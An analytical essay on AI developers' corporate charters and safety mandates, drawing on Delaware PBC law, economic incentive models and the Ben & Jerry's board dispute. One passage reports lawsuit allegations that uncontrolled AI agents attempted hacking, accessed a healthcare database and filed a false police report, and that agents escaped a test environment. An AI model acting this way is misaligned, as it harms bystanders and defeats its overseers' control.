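# How Public-Benefit Charters and Safety Mandates Change AI Developers' Incentives

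## What charters and safety duties require, and how ordinary firms differ

Most companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence are ordinary business corporations, whose directors work for the stockholders. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, have each written a public purpose into their founding documents and given people whom investors did not choose a say over their boards. Obligations that an organisation takes on in this way are charter duties. Legislatures have also begun to impose safety obligations on AI developers by statute, whatever their legal form, and these are mandated duties. Supporters of both expect them to make developers more careful than profit alone would. Whether they do depends on how they change what the directors, researchers, investors and public officials who make or police the decisions gain from safety and lose by neglecting it.

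### Why an ordinary firm pays for safety

Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, summarise the rule in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. Directors of an ordinary corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for the stockholders, who, as residual claimants, keep the gain when the company does well and bear the loss when it does badly. Directors may look after customers, staff or neighbours only as a means to that end.

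This still leaves room for safety, because unsafe products are often bad business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has a product to sell, but if he is right about customers, any seller has the same incentive. Failures also cost money directly, whether or not a firm has a charter. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company tells investors that it may discover a model's capabilities only after deployment, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense".

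Reputation matters too. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, notes that Google and Microsoft regularly publish accounts of their work on responsible AI, though neither has a public-benefit charter. Researchers with scarce skills can leave an employer whose conduct alarms them, and injured customers can sue. A scandal may also lead to legislation. President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, but the Democrats who won back Congress in November 2026 are pressing for regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

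### Where the commercial motive runs out

All of these pressures weaken when the injured party is neither a customer nor an investor. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against five developers in November. The complaint alleges, based on press reports, that AI agents acting without human control tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report. The alleged victims were all bystanders, who cannot take their business elsewhere. They can sue only if they learn what happened, trace the damage to one developer and can put a figure on the loss. Otherwise, someone other than the developer bears the loss. The agents in these examples came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both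 have public-benefit charters, so a charter does not eliminate the problem.

A firm's size also limits its incentive to prevent harm, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when the harm it might cause exceeds what it could pay. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage (the figures are invented). The expected harm to society is $100 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is only 1 per cent of its value, or $1 billion. A safeguard that halves the chance of that damage is worth $50 billion to society and $500 million to the stockholders, so a board that works for the stockholders alone will not pay more than $500 million for it. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company warns investors that advanced AI "could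 pose catastrophic or existential risks to society", but this warning does not increase the assets from which Anthropic could compensate anyone else.

A developer that holds a model back for three months of extra testing bears the whole cost of the delay, while a competitor may release a model in the meantime that exposes the public to much the same danger. Even if every developer might prefer that all of them wait, none may want to wait alone. In an interview with Boston 25 News, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their models' guardrails as less guarded Chinese models compete for the same users. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a commitment to slow down only if the whole industry does, and as a claim that the business will lose to its rivals unless AI systems come to improve AI systems.

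A charter can change what a firm's directors may consider and who chooses them, but it does not change the firm's assets or competitors.

### Whom each duty protects, and who can sue

A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors owe their duty to the mission and cannot enrich themselves with a share of the earnings, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains. State attorneys general enforce that duty, and members of the public generally cannot, so opponents of OpenAI's restructuring wrote an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. An attorney general who acts may win public credit but keeps none of the money at stake, and the office's lawyers have many other demands on their time. As written, the nonprofit duty is still the strictest of the charter duties. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition behind the letter, stresses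 that OpenAI's nonprofit directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all when they decide on safety.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with stockholders and, if it chooses, a stock-exchange listing. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the form in eight short sections. The company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation; Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its own as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Directors must then run the business in a manner that balances three things:

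- the pecuniary interests of the stockholders;
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit in the certificate.

The statute does not rank them or set a minimum for any. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as a company "required to advance its stated mission", and "advance" is a stronger verb than the one in the directors' duty.

PBCs and ordinary corporations differ most when control of the company changes hands. An ordinary board must then pursue the highest value reasonably available to stockholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Twitter: even if its directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held in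 *Drakes Landing*, its first written decision on the point, that PBC directors have no duty to seek the best price to the exclusion of everything else. Greco and Guarnera describe the case. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their holding from about 25 per cent of the common stock to nearly 85 per cent, and other stockholders sued. The court dismissed their claims on a different ground, a provision of the PBC statute that protects informed and disinterested decisions. The plaintiffs had conceded that the directors who approved the rescue were disinterested and independent. The case did not test whether the directors had given the public benefit enough weight, because the plaintiffs challenged only the search for better financial terms.

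The provision that decided the case gives any PBC board wide latitude. Under the Delaware Code, directors satisfy their duty if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not alone create a conflict of interest. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the required interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so in practice the company can shield that director from paying damages. The PBC form therefore lets directors spend stockholders' money on safety but makes it very hard to punish them if they don't.

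Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, the lesser of 2 per cent and $2 million worth. When OpenAI took its present form in October 2025, it valued a 26 per cent stake at about $130 billion, so 2 per cent was worth roughly $10 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026 at $111.50, and the company was soon worth around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Two per cent of that would be $40 billion, but because Anthropic is listed, plaintiffs need only about 18,000 shares, which a small fund or an organised group of activists could hold. Members of the public have no such right to sue, and the statute expressly relieves directors of any duty to a person on account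 of that person's interest in the public benefit.

The public also has no right to a progress report. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, the facts under those standards, and an assessment of success. The PBC can choose whether to publish the statement or have it certified by an outside party. A board that sets both the objectives and the standards can meet this duty without reducing any risk. This danger is known as compliance substitution, which means putting effort into meeting the formal terms of a duty instead of reducing the harm it was meant to address.

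Some developers add a mission guardian, a director or trustee whom investors do not choose and who can override them to protect the mission. Anthropic has a trust whose five members have no financial stake and generally elect and remove a majority of the board, though qualifications apply to one seat. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. These guardians choose and remove directors but do not manage the company. Taking a trust of this kind to court is hard because a trust set up for a purpose has no ordinary beneficiaries, and enforcement usually falls to whomever the trust's terms appoint.

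Guardians can also have different financial stakes in the company. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg note that OpenAI's foundation owns equity and plans to spend the proceeds on philanthropy, so it gains when the business makes money. It could therefore justify a lucrative military contract as a way to pay for medical research. Anthropic's trust can't use that justification because it receives nothing from the company's profits. Eldar and Ørberg are reasoning from how the organizations are designed, and they predict how boards will justify decisions more than they show how boards have decided.

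A statutory safety duty is imposed from outside the company. The legislature decides what developers must do, and an attorney general or regulator normally enforces the duty and can seek penalties without showing that the directors balanced competing interests badly. Private parties can sue only where a law lets them. The four nonprofits had to rely on California's general unfair-competition statute, which lets private plaintiffs sue if they have lost money or property. They claim, Boston 25 News reports, that they diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms that AI models could cause, and they want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models. They are suing Google and Meta on the same basis as Anthropic and OpenAI.

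A government agency has no stockholders whose interests could compete with safety. It answers to the officials who appoint its head and to the legislature that approves its budget, and they may care more about a launch date than about a hazard. People it injures can sometimes sue the government for compensation, but American law largely protects an agency's policy choices from such suits. No leading AI developer is a government agency today.

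The table draws on the companies' own documents and on the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety.

| Developer | Legal form | Who can sue over its public purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group PBC | PBC under the control of a nonprofit foundation | Holders of 2% of the stock; attorneys general can act against the foundation |
| Anthropic PBC | Listed PBC with a trust that elects directors | Holders of 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less |
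| Google, Meta | Ordinary for-profit | Nobody: no such purpose |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence (successor to xAI) | For-profit; xAI gave up benefit-corporation status in May 2024 | Nobody: xAI's stated purpose lapsed with that status |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | For-profit | Nobody: no such purpose |

### Telling safety from promises of safety

Promises are easy to observe because the people who make them want them to be seen. They appear in charters, prospectuses, speeches and safety frameworks. Safety frameworks are published documents in which developers say which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. On the day of the listing, Amodei pledged to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, and said that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. That pledge fits poorly with the conditional stance that thezvi finds in the prospectus.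 The Los Angeles Times noted that the term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the prospectus, which gives no assurance that the company will achieve it.

Safety performance covers both what an organisation does about risk and what harm results. Its conduct includes whether it ran the promised tests before a release, whether it held a model back when the results were bad, and how many people and how much computing power it gave to safety work. Evidence of conduct comes from the developer's own reports, outside evaluators, former employees and, once a company lists its shares, securities filings. Outcomes, such as intrusions, injuries and near misses, can be hard to interpret. According to the complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken out of their test environment in July 2026, and the number of similar events under investigation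 across the industry then grew from dozens to thousands. Some of that growth may reflect more dangerous models, but some surely reflects people looking harder, so a developer that searches its logs diligently can appear less safe than one that does not. Counting incidents also fails for the rarest harms, because a catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in ten years of records. Older industries offer more reliable evidence because they have had decades of inspections and accidents.

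Four questions allow a comparison between a charter and a statute, or between an AI developer and a power plant:

- What did the duty require?
- Who could enforce it, and what did they stand to gain?
- What happened when compliance was costly?
- What would an ordinary firm probably have done?

The exact wording of a duty matters because a board can hardly breach an instruction to balance competing interests. People with the right to enforce a duty also need a reason to do so. Compliance proves little either way when it requires little sacrifice, and Kreps told Boston 25 News that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

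The comparison with an ordinary firm is the hardest to make because nobody can observe one company under two legal forms at once. The substitutes are to compare a PBC with rivals such as Google and Meta, or to study companies that change form. Veeva Systems, a software developer, became a PBC in 2021 after eight years as a conventional listed company, while xAI gave up PBC status to become a conventional company. Neither method isolates the effect of legal form, because founders who already worry about safety are more likely to choose a charter. A PBC may be careful because of its founders rather than its legal form.

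## What economic theory predicts about missions, pay and safety effort

A founder who cares about safety still depends on other people to produce it. Researchers have to look for dangerous behaviour in a model, managers have to give them time for it, and directors have to accept the delay. Economists have studied the same problem in schools, prisons, hospitals and government offices, where no contract can fully describe good work. Their models help explain when a sense of mission makes up for missing rewards and when strong financial incentives overwhelm it.

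### Pay for work that is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) describe the multitask problem, in which strong rewards for work that is easy to measure draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. They begin with a dispute about teachers' pay. Test scores capture basic skills but miss curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. If a school pays for scores, its teachers may work harder, but they also have a reason to drop whatever the test does not cover. They also cite a teacher in South Carolina who had passed her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

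Their starkest result concerns a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can see whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. If the builder can shift attention freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to put all of it into speed. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even for a builder who does not mind risk. The proof assumes, as most earlier models did not, that people take some pleasure in work and will do a certain amount of it without a bonus, dividing their effort among tasks as the employer asks. A developer that relies on its researchers' sense of mission makes much the same assumption.

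Real bonuses usually shift some effort rather than all of it, as in the following illustration, whose numbers are invented. A worker chooses output effort *a*, which goes into new features and benchmark scores, and safety effort *s*, which goes into looking for dangerous behaviour. Her employer pays *p* for each unit of output effort and nothing for safety effort, which it cannot measure. She cares about safety anyway, and a unit of safety effort is worth *m* to her. Both kinds of effort tire her, and *g* measures how much harder one becomes as she does more of the other. She maximises

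p·a + m·s − ½(a² + s² + 2g·a·s)

She adds effort of each kind until one more unit costs her as much as it brings her, which means p = a + g·s and m = s + g·a. Together these give

a = (p − g·m)/(1 − g²) and s = (m − g·p)/(1 − g²)

With g = 0.5 and m = 0.4, her choices depend on output pay as follows.

| Output pay (p) | Output effort (a) | Safety effort (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
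| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

She cares about safety as much in the bottom row as in the top row, but she has stopped working on it because her output work leaves her so tired that even a little safety work isn't worth the effort to her. To bring safety effort back to 0.4 without changing her pay, the employer would have to raise *m* from 0.4 to 0.7.

Shares and share options raise *p* at a lab with a mission, just as bonuses do elsewhere. They pay staff when the company becomes more valuable, and revenue affects its value more visibly than preventing accidents does. A rising valuation can therefore draw effort away from safety even if the charter doesn't change. The effect is probably stronger for executives than for engineers. An executive who sets release dates can move the share price a good deal, but one engineer among thousands barely affects it, so her shares give her little reason to skip a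 test. Shares also reward some safety work, since an accident that lost the company customers or made it pay damages would lower their price. But they reward it only up to the company's own loss, which may be a small fraction of society's.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how strongly an employer should reward the measurable task. In this illustration, if variable pay carries no risk for the worker, their formula sets *p* at the value of a unit of output effort minus *g* times the value of a unit of safety effort. Suppose output effort is worth 1. A board that counts only the company's own losses might value safety effort at 0.8, so it would set *p* at 0.6 and get safety effort of about 0.13. A board whose charter leads it to count harm to outsiders might value safety effort at 1.5, so it would set *p* at 0.25 and get about 0.37, but output would fall from 0.53 to 0.07. A charter can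 therefore improve safety by leading the board to pay less for output. If the board pays the same as before, the charter can improve safety only through *m*, the staff's own motivation.

The illustration is simplified. Safety work sometimes makes output work easier. For example, tools for inspecting a model can help engineers fix it for customers. In such cases *g* is negative, and higher output pay increases safety effort. The illustration also holds *m* fixed, although high pay may attract people who care less about the mission, and it assumes that every unit of safety effort lowers risk.

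It also gives both tasks to one person. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer does better to put the tasks that are hardest to measure in one job and the easiest in another, so that strong rewards for output don't draw attention away from the hard-to-measure tasks. A developer can approximate this by paying a safety team fixed salaries. But it can't divide the decision to release a model in the same way, and an executive with a large shareholding may still make that decision.

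In the same paper, employers use restrictions in place of rewards where performance is hard to measure, which makes the rigid rules of bureaucracies look sensible. A statute that bars release before certain tests works the same way. An inspector can enforce it without putting a value on safety because she only has to check whether the tests took place, though it is harder for her to tell how carefully the staff ran them.

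### Savings that lower quality

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service itself rather than hire a contractor. Its main example is prisons. A prison's manager can look for savings, such as cheaper guards, and for improvements, such as better security. No contract can list every change in advance, so the outcome depends on who has the right to approve changes.

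A private contractor can introduce a saving without the government's approval. In another invented example, cheaper guards save $10 million a year but do $8 million of harm to prison conditions. Society gains $2 million, but the contractor gains $10 million, so it will put much more effort into finding such savings than the gain to society justifies. A public manager needs the government's approval, so the two sides bargain over the net gain of $2 million. The manager gets half of that at best, and less if the government could carry out the idea with somebody else in charge. So the public manager takes account of the harm but has little reason to look for savings.

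In the model, effort *e* saves money c(e) and reduces quality by an amount worth b(e), and each unit of effort costs the manager 1. Effort is socially optimal when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, where the saving from the last unit, minus the value of the lost quality, equals its cost. The contractor ignores b(e) and continues until c′(e) = 1, which is too far. The public manager stops where (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1, where λ is the share of the gain that the government cannot obtain without this particular manager. Because λ is at most 1, the public manager stops too soon.

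Contractors and public managers both do too little to improve quality, because each has to share the benefit with the government, and public managers generally do less. Hart and colleagues conclude that contractors are always cheaper but may deliver better or worse quality. Public operation is clearly better only if two conditions hold. First, the damage from cutting costs must be nearly as large as the savings. Second, either quality improvements must matter little, or public managers must have roughly as much reason to make them as contractors do.

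An ordinary AI developer that shortens a safety test is somewhat like the contractor, because it keeps the saving while much of the added risk falls on people outside the company. The problem may be even worse than in the prison model, which assumes that savings are always at least as large as the damage they do. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could fail, for instance if a contractor did not train its guards, but they set that possibility aside. A developer that cuts a few weeks of testing could easily expose outsiders to losses much larger than the saving.

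In their model, competition solves the problem if customers can judge quality, because a contractor that cuts corners then has to accept a lower price. Customers can judge whether an AI model writes good code, but they have less reason to find out whether it endangers other people, and would often be unable to.

The analysis also applies to mandated duties, since Hart and colleagues note that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract. A rule that requires a test before release will leave something open, such as how long the test lasts or how hard the testers try to make the model misbehave. A developer can save money on whatever the rule leaves open without breaking it. Compliance substitution starts this way, without any dishonesty, as managers look for savings wherever the rule's drafters could not specify quality.

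The account of public managers is more open to dispute. Hart and colleagues assume that governments can replace managers more easily than contractors. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* argues instead that public managers have weak incentives because they don't control the assets, and that they lack control because the government is more willing to cover their losses. If that is right, giving the head of a public AI laboratory more job security would not make the laboratory much more inventive about safety.

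### Giving up profit to win trust

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, explain why even a selfish founder might choose a legal form that stops her from taking profits out of the business. In their model, she collects payment before choosing quality, and no court can tell whether she delivered what the customer expected. Higher quality costs more money to provide, but she loses *b*, in reputation or peace of conscience, for each unit by which she falls short.

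A for-profit owner raises quality until the next unit costs *b* dollars, or c′(q) = b. The founder of a nonprofit can take a surplus only as perquisites, such as a nicer office or shorter hours, and a dollar of these is worth only *d* to her, where *d* is less than 1. Because she gains less from saving money on quality, she raises it further, until d·c′(q) = b. If quality *q* costs q²/2 and a dollar of perquisites is worth 50 cents to her, she delivers twice the quality of the for-profit owner. Customers who foresee this will pay more, donors will give more readily, and staff will risk learning skills useful only to her organisation. For some founders, these advantages are worth more than the profits they give up.

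A public benefit corporation gives up much less than a nonprofit. It can pay dividends, and its founders can grow rich from their shares, so a dollar of profit is still worth a dollar to them. The charter lets them spend money on safety but doesn't make keeping that money less attractive. The nonprofit mechanism applies much better to a mission guardian who owns no shares. Glaeser and Shleifer observe that nonprofits often reinforce their commitment by choosing board members who can't or don't want to enjoy the perquisites. Anthropic's trustees come close to this. Money has more appeal for the directors of OpenAI's foundation, which can spend its gains on causes they like.

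In the model, the customers who pay a premium are the people whom low quality would hurt. Bystanders pay an AI developer nothing, so it earns no premium by protecting them. The only remaining reason to protect them is the founder's conscience. If *b* includes concern for bystanders, nonprofit status makes that concern count for more, because the founder gains less money by ignoring it. This applies only to founders who already cared about bystanders.

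Glaeser and Shleifer also give reasons to expect such commitments to fail in a highly profitable industry. The more profitable the business, the more a founder gives up by taking her reward in perquisites instead of cash, so they infer that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. Nonprofit status also reassures nobody if the founder can convert to a for-profit company and keep the accumulated wealth. Founders are therefore most tempted to convert when the business has become very profitable, and the value of the commitment depends on how hard the law makes conversion.

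A reputation for quality can substitute for a charter. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extends the model to repeated sales and finds that founders prefer for-profit status when they can sustain such a reputation. Reputation should protect against faults that customers notice soon and remember, but much less against an accident that happens once and ends the company. Certification is another substitute. Diamond sellers are profit-seeking, but many buyers rely on grades from the Gemological Institute of America, itself a nonprofit. By analogy, an independent body that tests AI models might need the nonprofit form more than the developers do.

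Even a genuine nonprofit may behave like a business when money runs short. Warren points out in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* that the first dollars of surplus keep an organisation running, so they are worth nearly as much to a nonprofit as to any other organisation. A nonprofit's weaker incentive to make money affects its behaviour only after that need is met. Most charities can eventually pay their bills, but a developer that must raise billions of dollars for each new generation of models may never feel that it has reached that point.

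### Staff who share the mission

A charter can also change who applies for a job. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model an employee whose effort *e* is the probability that a project succeeds. Her disutility from effort is e²/2. If the project succeeds, her employer gains π, and she receives a bonus *b* and satisfaction θ, which is positive only if she cares about the employer's mission. She therefore chooses e = b + θ. If she has no better offer elsewhere, the best bonus for the employer is (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ exceeds π.

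With π = 0.6, an employee who works only for money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. An employee who also values the mission, with θ = 0.3, gets a bonus of 0.15 and succeeds 45 per cent of the time. The most attractive argument for a mission is that it raises effort without the strong rewards that cause the multitask problem. Among organisations with missions, those that pay the largest bonuses may perform worst, because they are making up for staff who do not believe in the work. This pattern can mislead outsiders.

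When profit-seeking firms compete hard for the same people, Besley and Ghatak find that an organisation with a mission has to pay larger bonuses too, though it can still pay less than its rivals by the amount that staff value the mission. This does no harm in their model, where there is only one task and a larger bonus makes success more likely. But a lab has at least two tasks, output and safety, and shares reward output better. Combined with Holmstrom and Milgrom's result, their finding suggests that a mission-driven lab in a competitive labour market will have to raise its rewards for output, even if they stay below its rivals', and may lose some of its staff's safety effort as a result, even if the people it hires are as devoted as before.

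Shared commitment has other drawbacks. Staff who chose an organisation for its mission lose motivation when its leaders or funders change that mission. This gives investors a reason to be cautious, but it also makes necessary changes harder. Besley and Ghatak see a board of trustees as a useful way to protect the mission from drift. They also warn that close agreement between staff and managers leads to conservatism. A lab's shared belief need not be about caution, either. A mission of "responsible development" of advanced AI can attract people who care mainly about responsibility, but also people who mainly want to build the technology, and an employer can't tell from the charter which kind it has hired.

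### Goals too vague to judge

The political scientist James Q. Wilson described similar problems in American government agencies in *Bureaucracy* (1989), without equations. He sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results. Managers who can observe both can run an office much like a factory. Those who can observe neither, as in much police work and teaching, have to rely on the staff's own standards or on rules about whatever is visible. Wilson thought that measurable work tends to drive out work whose results nobody can measure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces, found it easier to deal with hazards that cause accidents than with those that cause disease, because the cause is plain when a worker falls from a platform, but a cancer may appear fifteen years after the exposure.

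Wilson valued a strong sense of mission because it reduces the need for supervision, but he also saw that agencies neglect tasks outside their mission. Public ownership did not make engineers at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power producer, care equally about every public purpose. They took pride in generating cheap electricity and were slow to take environmental damage seriously.

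Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, give a formal reason why vague missions weaken effort. Officials seldom earn bonuses, but they work hard partly so that outsiders will think them able and offer them a promotion or another job. This incentive is weaker for officials who pursue several missions at once than for specialists, because a good result in one area reveals less about their ability. It weakens further when outsiders don't know which missions an official is pursuing, since they can't tell whether a poor result reflects low ability or different priorities. In this model, agencies with several missions also end up with less autonomy. Tirole (1994), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, adds that public bodies often answer to many people with different tastes, who have never agreed on how to weigh the goals.

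Directors of a public benefit corporation are in a similar position. They have to balance several interests, with no set weight for each, so they can explain disappointing profits by pointing to safety and harm from a model by pointing to the need to survive against competitors. An investor or future employer who looks only at results will struggle to tell a careful director from a careless one, so care does little for a director's career.

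A more exact duty would be easier to judge. If the law requires four specific tests before release, an enforcer can check whether the developer ran them, and a compliance officer can build a reputation for running them well. But the developer also learns which tests it can ignore. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between a broad duty that nobody can show a company has broken and a narrow duty that a company can meet while the danger shifts to areas the tests don't cover. The severity of this tradeoff depends on how closely the measurable tests track the actual risk, which is as much an engineering question as a legal one.

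### Who answers for the mission

Stockholders have reason to watch an ordinary company's directors and replace them, because stockholders are the residual claimants. Nobody has a comparable claim on the harm an AI developer avoids. A bystander who would have been injured never learns that she was spared, and no one overseeing the developer receives a share of the savings. Taking away a trustee's financial stake removes her reason to approve a reckless launch, but it also removes a reason to read the test results closely, ask awkward questions and work long hours before a release. She may do all this from conviction, but no investor can dismiss her if she doesn't.

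In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Harvard law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita make a broader case against such arrangements. They argue that letting directors weigh the interests of employees, customers and communities would not help those groups, because directors' pay, elections and future jobs would still depend on stockholders. But it would give directors an excuse for poor results, they argue, making them less accountable to stockholders, the only people who can discipline them. They add that it might delay effective laws by persuading legislators and the public that companies will solve social problems voluntarily.

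Bebchuk and Tallarita's evidence suggests that directors took stakeholder promises lightly. In 2019 the chief executives of many large American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group, committing their companies to serve all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies whether their boards had approved it, and 47 of the 48 that answered said no. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), they and Kobi Kastiel studied more than 100 sales of companies to private-equity buyers, all under state laws that allowed directors to consider employees and other groups. The directors negotiated good prices for stockholders, and often payments for executives, but obtained very little for anyone else.

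Colin Mayer, an economist at Oxford, replied in *Shareholderism Versus Stakeholderism – A Misconceived Contradiction* (2021) that a company's purpose should be to solve people's problems profitably without profiting from causing new ones. He thinks directors should be accountable for that purpose, and that a company should not count as profit any money it makes by leaving harm for others to repair. On this view, the vague duty to balance everybody's interests is the wrong target, because a proper purpose would give directors a clear goal and others a standard for judging them.

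Mayer's reply is strongest when the cost of the harm can be estimated. An accountant can estimate what it costs to clean a polluted river and subtract that from profits. Doing the same for a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that has not happened would be much harder, and the company's own staff would supply most of the information for the estimate. Mayer's proposal also needs somebody to enforce the company's purpose, and under current Delaware rules only stockholders can sue.

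The evidence from Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita applies only partly to AI developers. The directors they studied were permitted, but not required, to consider other groups, and stockholders still elected them. If mission guardians, such as a trust that owns no shares, elect most of the board, directors have less reason to put investors first. This weakens the claim that nothing will change but strengthens the claim about accountability, since the guardians may answer to nobody. Whether this arrangement is an improvement depends on the guardians' knowledge and character, which neither a charter nor an economic model can supply.

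Their warning about complacent legislators also matters more for safety than for wages. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary developer would attempt a dangerous release in 10 per cent of cases and outside inspectors would stop half of them, so dangerous releases would reach the public in 5 per cent of cases. A charter cuts the developer's rate to 8 per cent, but the inspectors trust the company more and stop only a quarter. Dangerous releases then reach the public in 6 per cent of cases, even though the company has become more careful. A charter could also increase scrutiny, since a company that advertises its good intentions gives journalists and campaigners a standard to hold it to.

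### Predictions that the cases can test

These arguments do not support a single forecast, because a mission can improve the staff and weaken the board in the same company, and a statute can force a useful test while drawing money from a better one. But each argument implies a prediction that observers could check against the records of real organisations. The first three rows of the table describe benefits, and the rest describe distortions.

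| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Decision-makers with no stake in profits delay or cancel risky projects that investors want. | They approve the same projects on the same timetable as ordinary boards. |
| Committed staff do safety work that nobody pays for, and accept smaller rewards for output. | Mission-driven organisations pay as much for output as their rivals, and safety staff leave or lose influence. |
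| A costly commitment wins business, recruits or official trust, so the organisation has a reason to keep it. | The organisation drops the commitment and loses nothing. |
| Safety effort shrinks when money is short, or when the profits from going faster become very large. | The organisation bears a large cost for safety at such a moment. |
| Staff put effort into documents and tests that an enforcer can check, and accidents do not fall. | Accidents fall as compliance improves. |
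| Nobody can prove a breach of a broad duty, so nobody enforces it. | An enforcer wins a case, or forces a change, on the broad duty alone. |
| Guardians act late, know too little or protect their own position. | They find and correct problems before outsiders do. |
| Regulators, customers and the press watch chartered or public organisations less closely than ordinary firms. | They inspect and criticise them at least as much. |

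## Boards that could override investors: Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and OpenAI in 2023

Few companies have let mission guardians overrule their investors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, know of only three that did so for a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the first two, the guardians defied investors over something they apparently thought the mission required, and lost. Fried and Reiter conclude that such guardians can be "worse than useless". Ben & Jerry's products pose no catastrophic risk, but the company has the longer record, because its independent directors held their powers for more than twenty years.

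### How Unilever and the directors divided Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote causes such as sustainable farming. By 1999 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, which attracted buyers. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (Van den Hoek, 2025) reports that Cohen and a group of investors offered $38 a share, but the consumer-goods multinational Unilever offered $43.60. The company's board insisted that any buyer agree to a separate, independent board to look after the social mission, and it accepted Unilever's offer in April 2000.

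The new board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, including one for the chief executive, whom it also appointed. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. They had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and they could veto any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever had primary responsibility for finance and operations. A licence to make and sell the ice cream concerns both the brand and operations, and van den Hoek notes that the agreement gave no guidance on resolving conflicts where these responsibilities overlapped. The two sides also promised to develop measures of social performance and to try to make them grow faster than sales, but she considers such promises unenforceable.

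For two decades the directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the directors' later court complaint, they objected that closing it would devastate the local economy and conflict with the mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. If that account is accurate, the directors saved jobs that an ordinary subsidiary would probably have cut.

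### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in territory beyond its 1967 borders, including the West Bank. In about 2014, activists began pressing the directors to end sales outside those borders. In July 2020 the board, by then chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. That October the company amended Zinger's licence to cover only the State of Israel, but he kept selling in the settlements. He apparently had little choice, since Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live.

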